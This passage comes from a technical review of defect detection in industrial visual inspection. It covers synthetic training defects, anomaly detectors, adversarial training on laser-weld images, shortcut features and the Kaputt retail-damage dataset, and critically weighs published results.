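| Images | Synthetic to real | Real to real | Gap | AUROC, synthetic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD textures | 42° | 15° | 27° | 0.995 |
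| MVTec AD objects | 65° | 37° | 28° | 0.87 |
| Load carriers | 73° | 23° | 50° | 0.70 |

AUROC falls as the angle grows. Wahyudi and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and they are right to be careful, because three groups in random order would line up this neatly one time in six. The gap, which corrects for the variety among real defects, fits less well, since it is nearly the same for textures and objects although their AUROC scores are far apart.

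The groups also differ in how visible the defects are. Suppose features are normally distributed with equal variance in all directions, and the classifier measures how far an image has moved along d_syn. An angle of θ between d_syn and the real direction then multiplies the separation between good and defective images by cos θ. If the real direction gives an AUROC of 0.88 on the carriers, a classifier 73° away from it gets 0.63, and one 42° away, as on the textures, gets 0.81. In this model, a better angle would help, but it would not bring the carriers close to 0.995.

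A stronger test would vary the angle on a single product and check whether the AUROC changes with it. The study couldn't do this because none of the recipes came close to the real defects. A large angle shows that the change learned from the synthetic images differs from the one that real damage causes, but it doesn't prove that the classifier relied on seams, which are only one of several possible causes.

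### Why three anomaly detectors did better

The same study trained three anomaly detectors with Perlin noise and no real defects. The detectors reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on the carriers, about the same as the classifier trained with 10 per cent of the real defects. That classifier scored higher than the detectors on two types of carrier, matched them on a third and scored lower on the fourth.

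The detectors use synthetic defects differently. In DRÆM, one network learns to restore the altered image to the good original, and a second learns to mark where the altered and restored images differ. The first network should therefore replace a real scratch with clean surface, and the second should mark the difference, even if the scratch looks nothing like a pasted texture. SuperSimpleNet adds random noise to an image's features inside the mask. DSR (Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj, 2022) describes an image with codes from fixed lists of 4,096 and swaps the codes inside the mask for others.

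Wahyudi and colleagues conclude that, for these methods, synthetic defects apparently only need to differ from good images. The noise comparison supports this conclusion, since SuperSimpleNet scored between 0.87 and 0.89 with all ten types of noise, and no type made DRÆM reliably better or worse than Perlin noise did. In the original tests on MVTec AD, DRÆM still had an AUROC of 0.962 when its synthetic defects were blobs of a flat colour, and 0.969 when they were rectangles.

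This has limits. With the researchers' own recipe, SuperSimpleNet's score fell to 0.42, which they attributed to masks that were too small. DSR's score dropped to 0.81, though not reliably below its usual score, and DRÆM's stayed at 0.87. The kind of difference can matter too. DSR normally favours replacement codes close to the original ones, but excludes the closest 5 per cent so that it doesn't learn to flag normal variation. When Zavrtanik and colleagues drew the codes at random, its AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 0.982 to 0.956. A detector probably learns little about faint defects from large, obvious changes.

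The gap between the classifier's 0.65 and the detectors' 0.87 or more may have other causes. The detectors learn from the exact outline of each synthetic defect, while the classifier gets only a label for the whole image and can't adjust its features. The DRÆM experiment above comes closest to a fair comparison, and there, removing the restoring network lowered the score on MVTec AD by four points.

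### When synthetic defects help a classifier

A classifier trained on synthetic defects can work well on factory images. The images in *ISP-AD* (Krassnig and Gruber, 2025) come from a production line that prints decorative plastic parts for cars. The dataset contains 312,674 defect-free image patches, 245,664 with synthetic defects and 711 with real ones, taken with three imaging set-ups that use different lighting.

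Their program draws a defect as a random walk that tends to keep its direction, which produces dots and thread-like lines resembling dust, fibres and scratches. It gives the line a random texture, changes the good patch accordingly, and discards the result if the defect is too faint to see. An expert looked at up to 100 examples for each set and adjusted the settings by hand.

The synthetic defects seem to have closely matched the real ones. Krassnig and Gruber used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of two sets of images. The distance was 54 to 57 between synthetic and real point-like defects, and about 54 between two sets of real ones. They caution that the real samples were small and that even two sets of good patches were 38 apart. The load-carrier defects did not match this closely by the measure used for them.

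Krassnig and Gruber trained five networks on up to 100,000 good patches and 100,000 patches with synthetic defects, and replaced on average one patch in 32 with a real defect. For comparison, they trained the same networks with only real defects, repeated until they made up half of the training patches. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient for one of the three set-ups. The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, and it suits test sets in which defects are rare.

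| Network | Synthetic only | 10 real only | 10 real, with synthetic | 172 real only | 172 real, with synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

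Unlike the carrier study, this comparison shows what the synthetic defects added. When the training set included ten real defects, adding synthetic ones raised every network's score by at least 0.13. With 172 real defects, adding synthetic ones raised scores by at most 0.05, and did not raise them at all for the two best networks. ResNet-18's false negative rate was 23 per cent with synthetic defects alone, 16 per cent with ten real ones added, and 4 per cent with all 172.

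In the set-up with bright, direct reflections, the program could not synthesise squeegee strokes, the broad marks left by the tool that spreads the ink. When trained only on synthetic defects, ResNet-18 missed 28 of 74 defective patches, and 23 of those 28 had defects that spread over a large area, such as squeegee strokes. Adding nine real point-like defects to the training data reduced the misses to 25, while adding nine real area defects reduced them to six. The type of real defect clearly mattered more here than the number. With 36 or more real defects, training on them alone was at least as good as training on a mixture of real and synthetic defects.

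Even when synthetic defects resembled real ones, classifiers trained on them sometimes missed the real ones. In the set-up shown in the table, ResNet-18 missed 22 defects after purely synthetic training, and 16 of them were point-like, the kind the program was designed to imitate. Many of these are only a few pixels across and have very little contrast.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Krassnig and Gruber had too few real defects for a separate validation set, so they used the test set to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold. They also ran each experiment with a single random seed. All the parts had the same design and came from the same site, so the study measured how well a classifier transfers from synthetic to real defects, but not how well it works with a new product or camera.

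In two of the three set-ups, a ResNet-18 trained only on synthetic defects also beat four anomaly detectors, the reverse of the result on the carriers. But the detectors were trained on at most 500 good patches, while the classifier had tens of thousands. This may explain much of the difference, particularly on parts whose printed pattern varies a lot.

Real defects can also improve an anomaly detector, as real inspection photographs improved the bridge classifiers. Zavrtanik and colleagues trained DSR on KolektorSDD2 and measured average precision, which is high if the detector gives real defects higher scores than good parts. It was 87.2 per cent with synthetic defects alone, 91.4 after they added 16 real defects with outlines, 94.6 with 53 and 95.2 with all 246. A network designed for labelled defects scored 83.2 per cent with 16 outlined defects, 89.1 with 53 and 95.4 with 246, so DSR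 was no longer ahead when all 246 had outlines.

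## Adversarial training on laser-weld images

Adversarial training alters training images to make the current model fail, whereas a program that draws synthetic defects works independently of what the classifier has learned so far. Researchers hope that a model that correctly classifies images despite the worst small changes will also do so despite dust, sensor noise and a dimmer lamp.

### A minimum over a maximum

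Ordinary training looks for the network settings θ that give the lowest average loss over the N training images. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that any permitted change to that image can cause:

min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ max_{δᵢ ∈ Δ} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The perturbation δᵢ contains one number to add to each pixel of image xᵢ, and Δ is the set of permitted perturbations. The maximization finds the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, and the minimization then adjusts the network to reduce its loss on the perturbed image. The label yᵢ stays the same, which is correct only if no permitted perturbation removes what the label refers to.

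Developers usually define Δ with either a per-pixel limit or a total limit. A per-pixel limit lets every pixel change by up to ε. A total limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a big change to a few pixels can reach the limit.

Small changes to individual pixels matter because they add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and sums the results. Turning one pixel from black to white moves the sum by 0.255. Changing every pixel by 8 of the 255 grey levels, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the sum by 401.

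Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with a series of small steps, each of which needs a forward and backward pass through the network. With ten steps per image, every update takes eleven of these passes instead of one, so a one-day training run takes eleven days. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

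*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best case for using adversarial training against shortcuts. It treats a feature as a number f(x) computed from the image, scaled to have a mean of 0, and the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and robust if that average stays above zero even after the worst permitted perturbation of every image. A non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it predict the opposite label.

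For example, suppose most rejects in a factory are photographed by a second camera, whose sensor leaves a faint pattern that changes pixel values by up to two grey levels. Inspectors would not see the pattern, but a network could use it as a shortcut. A perturbation limited to 8 grey levels per pixel could erase the pattern from the rejects and add it to good parts, so a network that relied on it would have a high adversarial loss. Adversarial training would push the network towards using the defect instead, provided the defect was more visible than the pattern.

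Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary networks do use such features. They slightly altered CIFAR-10 photographs so that an ordinary network assigned each one to a chosen class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person, but a network trained on the relabelled photographs still did well on unaltered test photographs, so the faint alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

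They also built a training set whose images kept mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained normally on those images was considerably harder to fool. But Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with perturbations limited to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, and got a much weaker result. Their new network classified only 2.0 per cent of perturbed test images correctly, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained one. They found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features, which would explain the gap.

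Crawford and colleagues also argue that many adversarial examples exploit no predictive feature. They perturbed images to fool one network, then checked whether the perturbations also changed the predictions of four copies trained from other random starting points. Copies trained on the same data tend to learn the same predictive features, so a perturbation that fools only one of them probably exploits a flaw peculiar to that copy. When perturbations were kept small, a sizeable share of the successful ones fooled only one network, and adversarial training protected well against these. On CIFAR-10, the protection failed at a limit of about 32/255, where the perturbations were large enough to alter the predictive features themselves. A network can therefore become harder to fool without changing which features it relies on.

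### Five thousand images of defective welds

García, García and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Defect Detection models using Adversarial-based Data Augmentation*, tried a simplified version of adversarial training in a factory setting. They had 5,000 images, all of defective laser welds on common rails, the pipes that supply fuel to an engine's injectors. They used 70 per cent for training, 15 per cent for validation and 15 per cent (750 images) for testing. Their model was YOLOv8, an object detector that draws a box around each defect it finds and gives each box a confidence score.

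García and colleagues first trained the detector in the ordinary way. They then altered training images in small steps until the detector reported no defect, a target they chose because missed defects are the main risk in a factory. The altered images kept their original labels, and the researchers trained the detector further on the original and altered images together. They left out images with an unusually high loss, which they regarded as outliers. In a second version, they also added random noise to the altered images.

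This falls short of the full objective in two ways. The program made its images against a detector that had finished its first round of training, and did not make new ones as the detector changed. The detector could learn to handle those images and still fail on new ones made against it. The program also fixed the size of each step but set no limit on the total perturbation. The weld results are therefore weak evidence about what full adversarial training would do.

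The score was mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For mAP50, the overlap must be at least 0.5. A box of the right size just passes if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

The scoring program ranks the boxes by confidence and records the precision each time it reaches another true defect. In its simplest form, average precision is the mean of those values, with a zero for every defect the detector misses. If there are four defects and the ranked boxes are right, right, wrong and right, the values are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0, and the average precision is 0.69. The "mean" in mAP is over types of defect, but the weld detector treats all defects as one type. The stricter mAP50:95 averages the results for overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

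| Training method | mAP50, clean images | mAP50:95, clean images |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial images | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial images with noise | 0.86 | 0.63 |

Adversarial images alone thus seem slightly worse than flips and rotations. However, it is unclear whether the detectors in the last two rows also had ordinary augmentation. If they did not, 0.82 should be compared with 0.81, and the adversarial images brought a gain of 0.01 instead of a loss of 0.02.

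### Results on degraded weld images

García and colleagues then degraded the test images at five levels of severity, using simulated disturbances from a benchmark for self-driving cars. The table gives mAP50, and the last column is the average of the five levels.

| Training method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.552 |
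| Adversarial images | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.564 |
| Adversarial images with noise | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.596 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.584 |
| Ordinary and adversarial | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.592 |
| Ordinary and adversarial with noise | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.610 |

For a detector that already had ordinary augmentation, adversarial images raised the average by 0.008, and the noise raised it by another 0.018. Without ordinary augmentation, the gains were 0.012 and 0.032. Ordinary augmentation alone, such as flips and rotations, raised the average by 0.032. That is more than adversarial images did in either case, and it requires no search for the worst perturbation.

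None of the methods slowed the decline much. Between the mildest and the strongest level, the detector with ordinary augmentation dropped by 0.50. Adding adversarial images reduced the drop to 0.49, and adding noise as well brought it back to 0.50. The best detector led by 0.02 at the strongest level, but it already had that lead at the mildest.

García and colleagues conclude that their method significantly improves both accuracy and robustness, but the differences in score are too small to support that. Both detectors trained without adversarial images scored 0.01 higher on mildly degraded images than on clean ones. Degradation is unlikely to have made defects easier to find, so a 0.01 difference between two training methods could easily be chance too. The adversarial detectors did at least as well as their baselines at every level of degradation, but these results are not independent,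 because each detector seems to have been trained once and tested on the same 750 images at every level. Repeated training runs would show how much the scores vary by chance.

The most important missing comparison is a detector trained with noise but without adversarial images. Noise accounted for most of the improvement, and mild noise had also helped Fu and colleagues' steel classifier, which had no adversarial training. Noisy copies of the original weld images might well have helped as much. The adversarial detectors also trained for longer, so a fair baseline would train for the same extra time on ordinary copies.

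The images also all came from one proprietary collection, with no test on another production line, so the test images would share any shortcut in the training images. The collection has no sound welds, so the study can't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a good part. García and colleagues give no score on adversarial images, so it is unclear whether the detector became any harder to fool. They do recommend testing the method on other datasets.

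### Five defences on soother parts

Adversarial training did better in an inspection testbed, on the task it was designed for. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning for Visual Inspection* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes tests on photographs of the upper part of a baby's soother made by Philips. The concern was that somebody might tamper with the inspection camera to make the classifier pass defective soothers as good.

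The classifier was 93 to 98 per cent accurate on ordinary images. Three of four published methods for making adversarial examples cut its accuracy to below 30 per cent, and the fourth cut it to 84 per cent. The project then tested five defences against each attack. One was adversarial training, and the other four cleaned up the image before the network received it, for example by smoothing or compressing it.

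Three of the four clean-up methods restored accuracy to 98 per cent against one attack, but none worked against the two most damaging ones. Rožanec and colleagues judged adversarial training the best of the five defences. Slightly inconsistently, they also write that all the defences failed against those two attacks, but they presumably mean the four clean-up methods. They show the results for adversarial training only as bars in a chart, so it is hard to tell how well it worked.

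This is a reason to consider adversarial training where sabotage is a realistic threat. The testbed did not include a new lamp, a new product or a planted shortcut, so it can't show whether the method helps in those cases.

### Why a small limit leaves large shortcuts

Whether adversarial training removes a shortcut depends on how visible the shortcut is compared with the defect. Suppose a crack is 4 grey levels darker than the metal around it, a stamp on most rejects is 200 levels darker, and each pixel may change by up to 8 levels. A perturbation can erase the crack by brightening it by 4 levels. It can only reduce the stamp's contrast to 184 levels, by brightening the ink by 8 and darkening the surroundings by 8.

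The network therefore trains on images that are still labelled "defective" and still show the stamp but no longer show the crack. The stamp becomes the more reliable predictor, as it does when an augmentation blurs the defect. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, a planted pixel of extreme colour survived adversarial training for the same reason.

A per-pixel limit of ε can remove a contrast of up to 2ε. A limit of 1 grey level would leave at least half of the crack's contrast, but it would also leave part of any shortcut with a contrast above 2. Any limit large enough to erase a shortcut with more contrast than the defect can also erase the defect. The method suits shortcuts that are fainter than the defect, such as the sensor pattern above.

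### More reliance on backgrounds

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that adversarial training can even create reliance on a shortcut. The paper analyzes a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of features and is trained with squared error. It proves that the worst perturbation within a limit ε increases the size of each error by ε times the size of the weights. If ε limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, the size of the weights is the square root of their summed squares. If ε limits the change to each feature separately, it is the sum of their absolute values.

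The earlier example, in which a crack and brightness have a correlation of 0.9, shows the effect if we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcome. The table uses the formula from Moayeri and colleagues to compare the correct weights, 1 for the crack and 0 for brightness, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, at a limit of 0.5. In the last row, brightness is measured on a scale three times as large, so a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as 0.3 did before.

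| Limit on the perturbation | Loss, crack only | Loss, crack and brightness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Total | 0.340 | 0.275 |
| Per feature | 0.340 | 0.412 |
| Per feature, larger brightness scale | 0.340 | 0.295 |

Without an adversary, using brightness makes the predictions worse. When the adversary's total change is limited, using brightness lowers the loss, because the adversary has to divide that change between two features. An L2 penalty similarly moved weight from the crack to brightness. When the limit applies to each feature separately, the adversary can change both by the full amount, so spreading the weight brings no benefit unless the shortcut has the larger scale, as the stamp does compared with the crack.

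The real tests used 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, covering two sizes of ResNet, both kinds of limit and five strengths of each. One test put the object in each picture on a new background, taken from another picture of either the same class or a random class. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random-class backgrounds measures how much a network relies on the background. This drop was larger than an ordinary network's in nine of the ten networks with a total limit, but in only five of the ten with a per-pixel limit. One ResNet-50 with a total limit lost 18.9 per cent of its accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 9.7 per cent for the ordinary version.

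Moayeri and colleagues then retrained the final layers on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water. The background matches the type of bird in 95 per cent of the training images. The accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger than an ordinary network's for all ten networks trained with a total limit and for six of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit. The evidence is good for total limits, but the per-pixel results, five and six out of ten, are about what chance would produce.

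Their comparison with ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in people's homes, is less convincing. Adversarially trained networks lost a larger share of their accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary ones, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to shortcuts that fail on these images. But ObjectNet also shows objects at unusual angles, such as a chair from above, and this can lower accuracy even in a network that doesn't rely on the background.

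Another of their experiments shows that resistance to attack can mislead as a proxy. They tinted the images of five CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and those of the other five slightly green, with some exceptions. The more reliably the tint indicated which group an image belonged to, the more accurate the network became under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way. So a developer could see a better robustness score because the network had a shortcut to use.

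Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) provide a more direct test in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, using real photographs that contain a shortcut but not the object. One of their 100 shortcuts is a bird feeder, which networks classify as a hummingbird. The researchers collected 75 pictures of each shortcut and used AUROC to measure how well a network's predicted probability for the object separates pictures of the object from pictures of the shortcut alone. A network that doesn't rely on the shortcuts should have an average AUROC close to 1.

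Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 0.630 and 0.651, compared with 0.851 for an ordinary ResNet-50. However, Neuhaus and colleagues used the first network's features to find the shortcuts and choose the images, which probably lowered its score. Both adversarially trained networks also classified fewer than 58 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50. An ordinary ResNet-101 scored only 0.748, so factors other than adversarial training clearly matter too.

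Adversarial training also helped them find shortcuts. They had a program generate images that each strongly activate one component of a network's features. An ordinary network yields meaningless noise, but an adversarially trained one yields recognisable feeders or leaves. People checked all 1,000 classes this way in about 13 hours and found 322 shortcuts. Subtracting the contribution of those components from the output raised the first network's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.6 points.

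### Noise, fog and contrast

García and colleagues added white noise to imitate sensor noise and changes in lighting. An older experiment suggests that this may imitate sensor noise but make a classifier worse at handling changes in lighting. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained one type of network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested it on 15 kinds of image degradation. The table gives percentage accuracy for some of these kinds, averaged over five levels of severity. Shot noise is the speckle seen in photos taken in dim light.

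| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Average of all 15 kinds | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

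Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. Noise mostly changes fine detail, while fog and lower contrast mainly affect broad areas of light and dark. Adding noise in training and adversarial training both teach the network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad areas, so it does better on noise and worse on fog.

The figures for adversarial training support this on fog but hardly on contrast. The network lost 9 points on clean images, and that general decline is enough to explain the losses of about 5 points on contrast and 8 on brightness. Only the 17-point loss on fog is much larger. The trade-off is much clearer for training with added noise, which lowered accuracy by 25 points on contrast but by less than 3 on clean images.

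The weld study reports one score per severity level, averaged over the disturbances. If the added noise made the detector better on noisy images and worse on low-contrast ones, the average could still rise. Separate scores for each disturbance would show this.

AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of alterations, had the best average. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes beforehand, so the network was not trained on the alterations used in those two tests. They doubt that augmentation alone will solve the problem, and one of their experiments shows why disturbances are hard to imitate. When they added random noise with the same mixture of frequencies as fog to the training images, accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent. Matching the frequencies was not enough because random blotches look nothing like an even haze.

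The shift away from fine detail could be a particular problem in inspection. If adversarial training affects a defect classifier as it affected these networks, the classifier would rely less on fine detail, such as a hairline crack, and more on lamp light, which varies slowly across the image. Neither the weld study nor the soother testbed checked for this.

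## Defect classifiers trained on a large and varied dataset

If narrow datasets cause the failures described so far, a classifier trained on thousands of different products should do well on products it has never seen. *Kaputt* (2025), by Höfer, Henning and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Oxford, introduces a dataset that can test this. The dataset, also called Kaputt, has 238,421 photographs of 48,376 retail items from Amazon's logistics operations, such as books, cardboard boxes and goods in plastic bags, whereas MVTec AD has 15 categories.

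### How Amazon collected the images

Annotators labelled 100,267 of the photographs, and 29,316 of those show a defect. The defects fall into seven types: penetration (holes, tears and cuts), deformation (dents and crushes), actuation (a box, bag or book that has come open), deconstruction, spillage, superficial damage (dirt and scratches) and missing units. The other photographs are unlabelled reference images, up to three per item, and over 99 per cent of them show the item undamaged.

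Höfer and colleagues used 85 per cent of the labelled images for training, 5 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing. They split by item, so no test item appears in training. They also excluded items that had no photograph in good condition, because a classifier could have learned that those products are always defective. Two item numbers may still refer to almost the same package, such as two sizes of one detergent, so some test items probably closely resemble training items.

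Kaputt covers a wide range of products and poses, but its camera setup and lighting hardly vary. Every item lay in a tray under a 12-megapixel camera pointing straight down, inside an enclosed station with constant LED lighting.

To find enough defects, the team first collected items that workers had flagged, then used a classifier trained on the early labels to search for more. Defects that neither the workers nor that classifier noticed are probably missing from the test set, so the share of missed defects may be higher in real use than in the test.

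### Many defective examples, then few

The table shows each model's AUROC, in per cent, and the share of defects it misses when its threshold is set to flag 1 per cent of good items. ViT-S is a small vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images, and AutoGluonMM is a tool that builds a classifier automatically. WinCLIP adapts CLIP to anomaly detection, and Pixtral is a general model for images and text.

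| Model | Trained on Kaputt | Reference images | AUROC | Defects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | yes | no | 94.27 | 40.6 |
| AutoGluonMM | yes | no | 92.47 | 53.7 |
| ResNet50 | yes | no | 88.36 | 70.0 |
| AutoGluonMM | yes | yes | 84.29 | 86.7 |
| PatchCore, retrained features | yes | yes | 60.14 | 97.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | no | 56.96 | 99.7 |
| CLIP | no | no | 56.05 | 98.5 |
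| PatchCore | no | yes | 54.69 | 97.8 |
| WinCLIP | no | yes | 52.41 | 98.4 |
| Pixtral | yes | no | 51.44 | 96.4 |

An AUROC of 94 per cent on unseen products is impressive, but the false negative rate is still high. About 32 per cent of the test images show a defect. In a warehouse where only 1 per cent of items were defective, ViT-S at this threshold would catch 59 of the 100 defective items in a batch of 10,000 and also flag 99 good ones.

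When Höfer and colleagues trained a classifier on a set with only 1 per cent defective images, its AUROC was 74.4 per cent. Amazon's *Novel “Kaputt” dataset sets new benchmark for large-scale visual defect detection* describes such a low share of defects as the more realistic situation. If they kept all the good training images, 1 per cent would be about 600 defective images, compared with roughly 25,000 in the full training set. Even 600 is more defective images than KolektorSDD2 contains, so a wide range of good products did not make up for the shortage of damaged ones.

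The reference images made AutoGluonMM worse, probably because it averages the features of all the images. Suppose a tear raises one feature from 0 to 1 in the inspected image, and three reference images show the item intact. The average over the four images is 0.25, so the evidence for the tear is much weaker. Subtracting the references' average from the inspected image would have kept the full difference of 1.

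### Why the anomaly detectors failed

PatchCore did well on MVTec AD, where it had hundreds of images of defect-free objects in nearly the same pose. On Kaputt, it had at most three reference images per item, often showing another side of the package. Höfer and colleagues examined 50 of PatchCore's false alarms and attributed 42 to harmless differences between the item and its reference images.

PatchCore could not benefit from the breadth of the dataset, because it builds a new memory bank for each item and learns nothing from the other products. Retraining its feature network on Kaputt's labelled images improved its performance by only about five points.

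The general-purpose models did no better. CLIP sometimes seemed to base its answer on text printed on the item, and Pixtral's accuracy stayed close to chance even after training on 10,000 labelled examples. Claude received five defective examples, but at reduced resolution. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

### Material and site as possible shortcuts

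A broad dataset can still contain shortcuts. In Kaputt's test set, 56 per cent of the paper items are defective but only 14 per cent of the hard plastic ones. Ranking items only by their material's defect rate in that set would give an AUROC of 61.4 per cent, higher than any of the anomaly detectors or general-purpose models achieved.

ViT-S learned more than this rule, which is no better than guessing within a single material. Its AUROC was between 88.7 and 99.2 per cent for every material.

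The site is harder to rule out as a shortcut. Eight example images published with ResNet50's results have file names containing what look like Amazon's codes for warehouses in Spain and Germany. The four defective items all have the code BCN1, and the four good ones have DUS4 or HAM2. Eight hand-picked images are far too few to establish a pattern. But if most of the defects did come from one warehouse, any small difference between the stations would be a shortcut, and splitting by item would not expose it. Höfer and colleagues report results by material and defect type, but not by site.

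### Printed holes and natural creases

Some of the remaining false alarms come from packages with designs that look like damage, such as a printed hole. These made up 5 of the 50 sorted false alarms for ViT-S, 8 for ResNet50 and 10 for AutoGluonMM without references.

This rule is too loose, like the one that marked concrete joints as cracks, but it is not quite a shortcut. The classifier is still treating a surface pattern as damage, and the information needed to correct the error often exists, because a reference image would show the same "hole" on an intact copy. A good test would be to print the design on other packages and photograph them beside packages with real holes. Light from the side might also show which holes have depth.

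A crease can be damage on a box but normal on a bag, so the classifier needs information about how the item should look. Höfer and colleagues list deformable items among the hard cases, but their results don't show that soft packaging is harder in general. ViT-S had an AUROC of 96.3 per cent on loose plastic bags and 91.9 per cent on cardboard, and the other two classifiers trained without references also scored higher on bags. The defects on bags may have been more obvious.

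Other errors come from ambiguous images. Höfer and colleagues show a CD case with a thin stripe that could be a crack or a reflection, and no classifier could tell which from one photograph. They classed 15 of the 50 false alarms from ViT-S as "minuscule", presumably meaning marks too slight for the annotators to count as defects, and found no clear cause for another 22.

Of the 50 missed defects sorted for ViT-S, 27 were subtle and 19 were confident errors. The confident errors are the most likely to reveal a mistaken rule, but sorting them doesn't identify the feature responsible. Printed designs are the best evidence that a classifier has learned to treat some other pattern as damage, but they account for only 10 to 20 per cent of the sorted false alarms.

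### Breadth or size?

Kaputt shows that a classifier can recognise damage on products it has never seen if it trains on enough damaged products. It doesn't show whether this is due to the variety of products or the number of images, because reducing the defective images to 1 per cent also reduced the number of different products that appeared damaged. Höfer and colleagues don't report a comparison that would separate the two, such as training one classifier on 5,000 images of 50 products and another on 5,000 images of 2,500 products, with equal shares of defects, and testing both on the same new products.

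They also report no test that held out a site or a camera. Training on a wider range of products may not help a classifier with a new site or camera, and merging public bridge datasets from several cameras did not improve results on real inspections. The images in *Prototype-Guided Dynamic Domain Modulation and a Large-Scale Multi-SKU Benchmark for Shampoo Bottle* (2026) come from production lines and vary in camera elevation as well as brand, so they might be better for testing new viewpoints.

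An extension called Kaputt 2 served as the retail track of the 2026 VAND challenge. Guerrero (2026), in *Defect Detection Gets Real*, writes that the winning entries show the gap between controlled benchmarks and the real world can be closed, but this is a sponsor's claim, published without scores. Guerrero also says the images were captured without a controlled set-up, which is wrong at least for the original Kaputt.

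### Few-shot inspection with pretrained models

Broad pretraining might make a broad defect dataset unnecessary. In *Beyond CLIP*, Megahed and Chen (2026) tested two pretrained models, Jev and Clef-Flash, which take an image, a question and a description of each possible answer, and return a probability for each answer. Without retraining, the models were given two good and two defective reference images with each image to inspect. For comparison, CLIP matched each image against 50 references per class in four cases and 10 per class for the pans.

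The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the share of defects missed in brackets. In each case, half of the test images show a defect.

| Case | Labelled images per class | Jev | Clef-Flash | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal pans | 10 | 100.0 (0.0) | 88.5 (23.1) | 64.1 (71.8) |
| 3D-printing extrusion | 75 | 75.0 (40.0) | 71.0 (42.0) | 71.5 (18.0) |
| Textiles | 75 | 96.5 (7.0) | 84.0 (19.0) | 97.5 (3.0) |
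| Missing pipe staples | 67 | 94.0 (8.0) | 99.0 (0.0) | 57.0 (68.0) |
| Simulated microstructures | 75 | 90.2 (17.8) | 86.7 (24.9) | 93.3 (11.1) |

These are good results for so few images, but the second column shows that the method needed more than two per class. In four of the cases, an AI agent used 48 more images per class to improve the descriptions of good and defective parts, and Megahed and Chen used another 17 to 25 per class to calibrate the probabilities. Broad pretraining alone was not enough for pipe staples, where Clef-Flash's accuracy without the improved descriptions was 53 points lower, no better than guessing.

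On extrusion, Jev was 3.5 points more accurate than CLIP but missed more than twice as many defects. CLIP separated good pans from defective ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.9 per cent, but calibration on ten images per class lowered its accuracy from 91.0 to 64.1 per cent.

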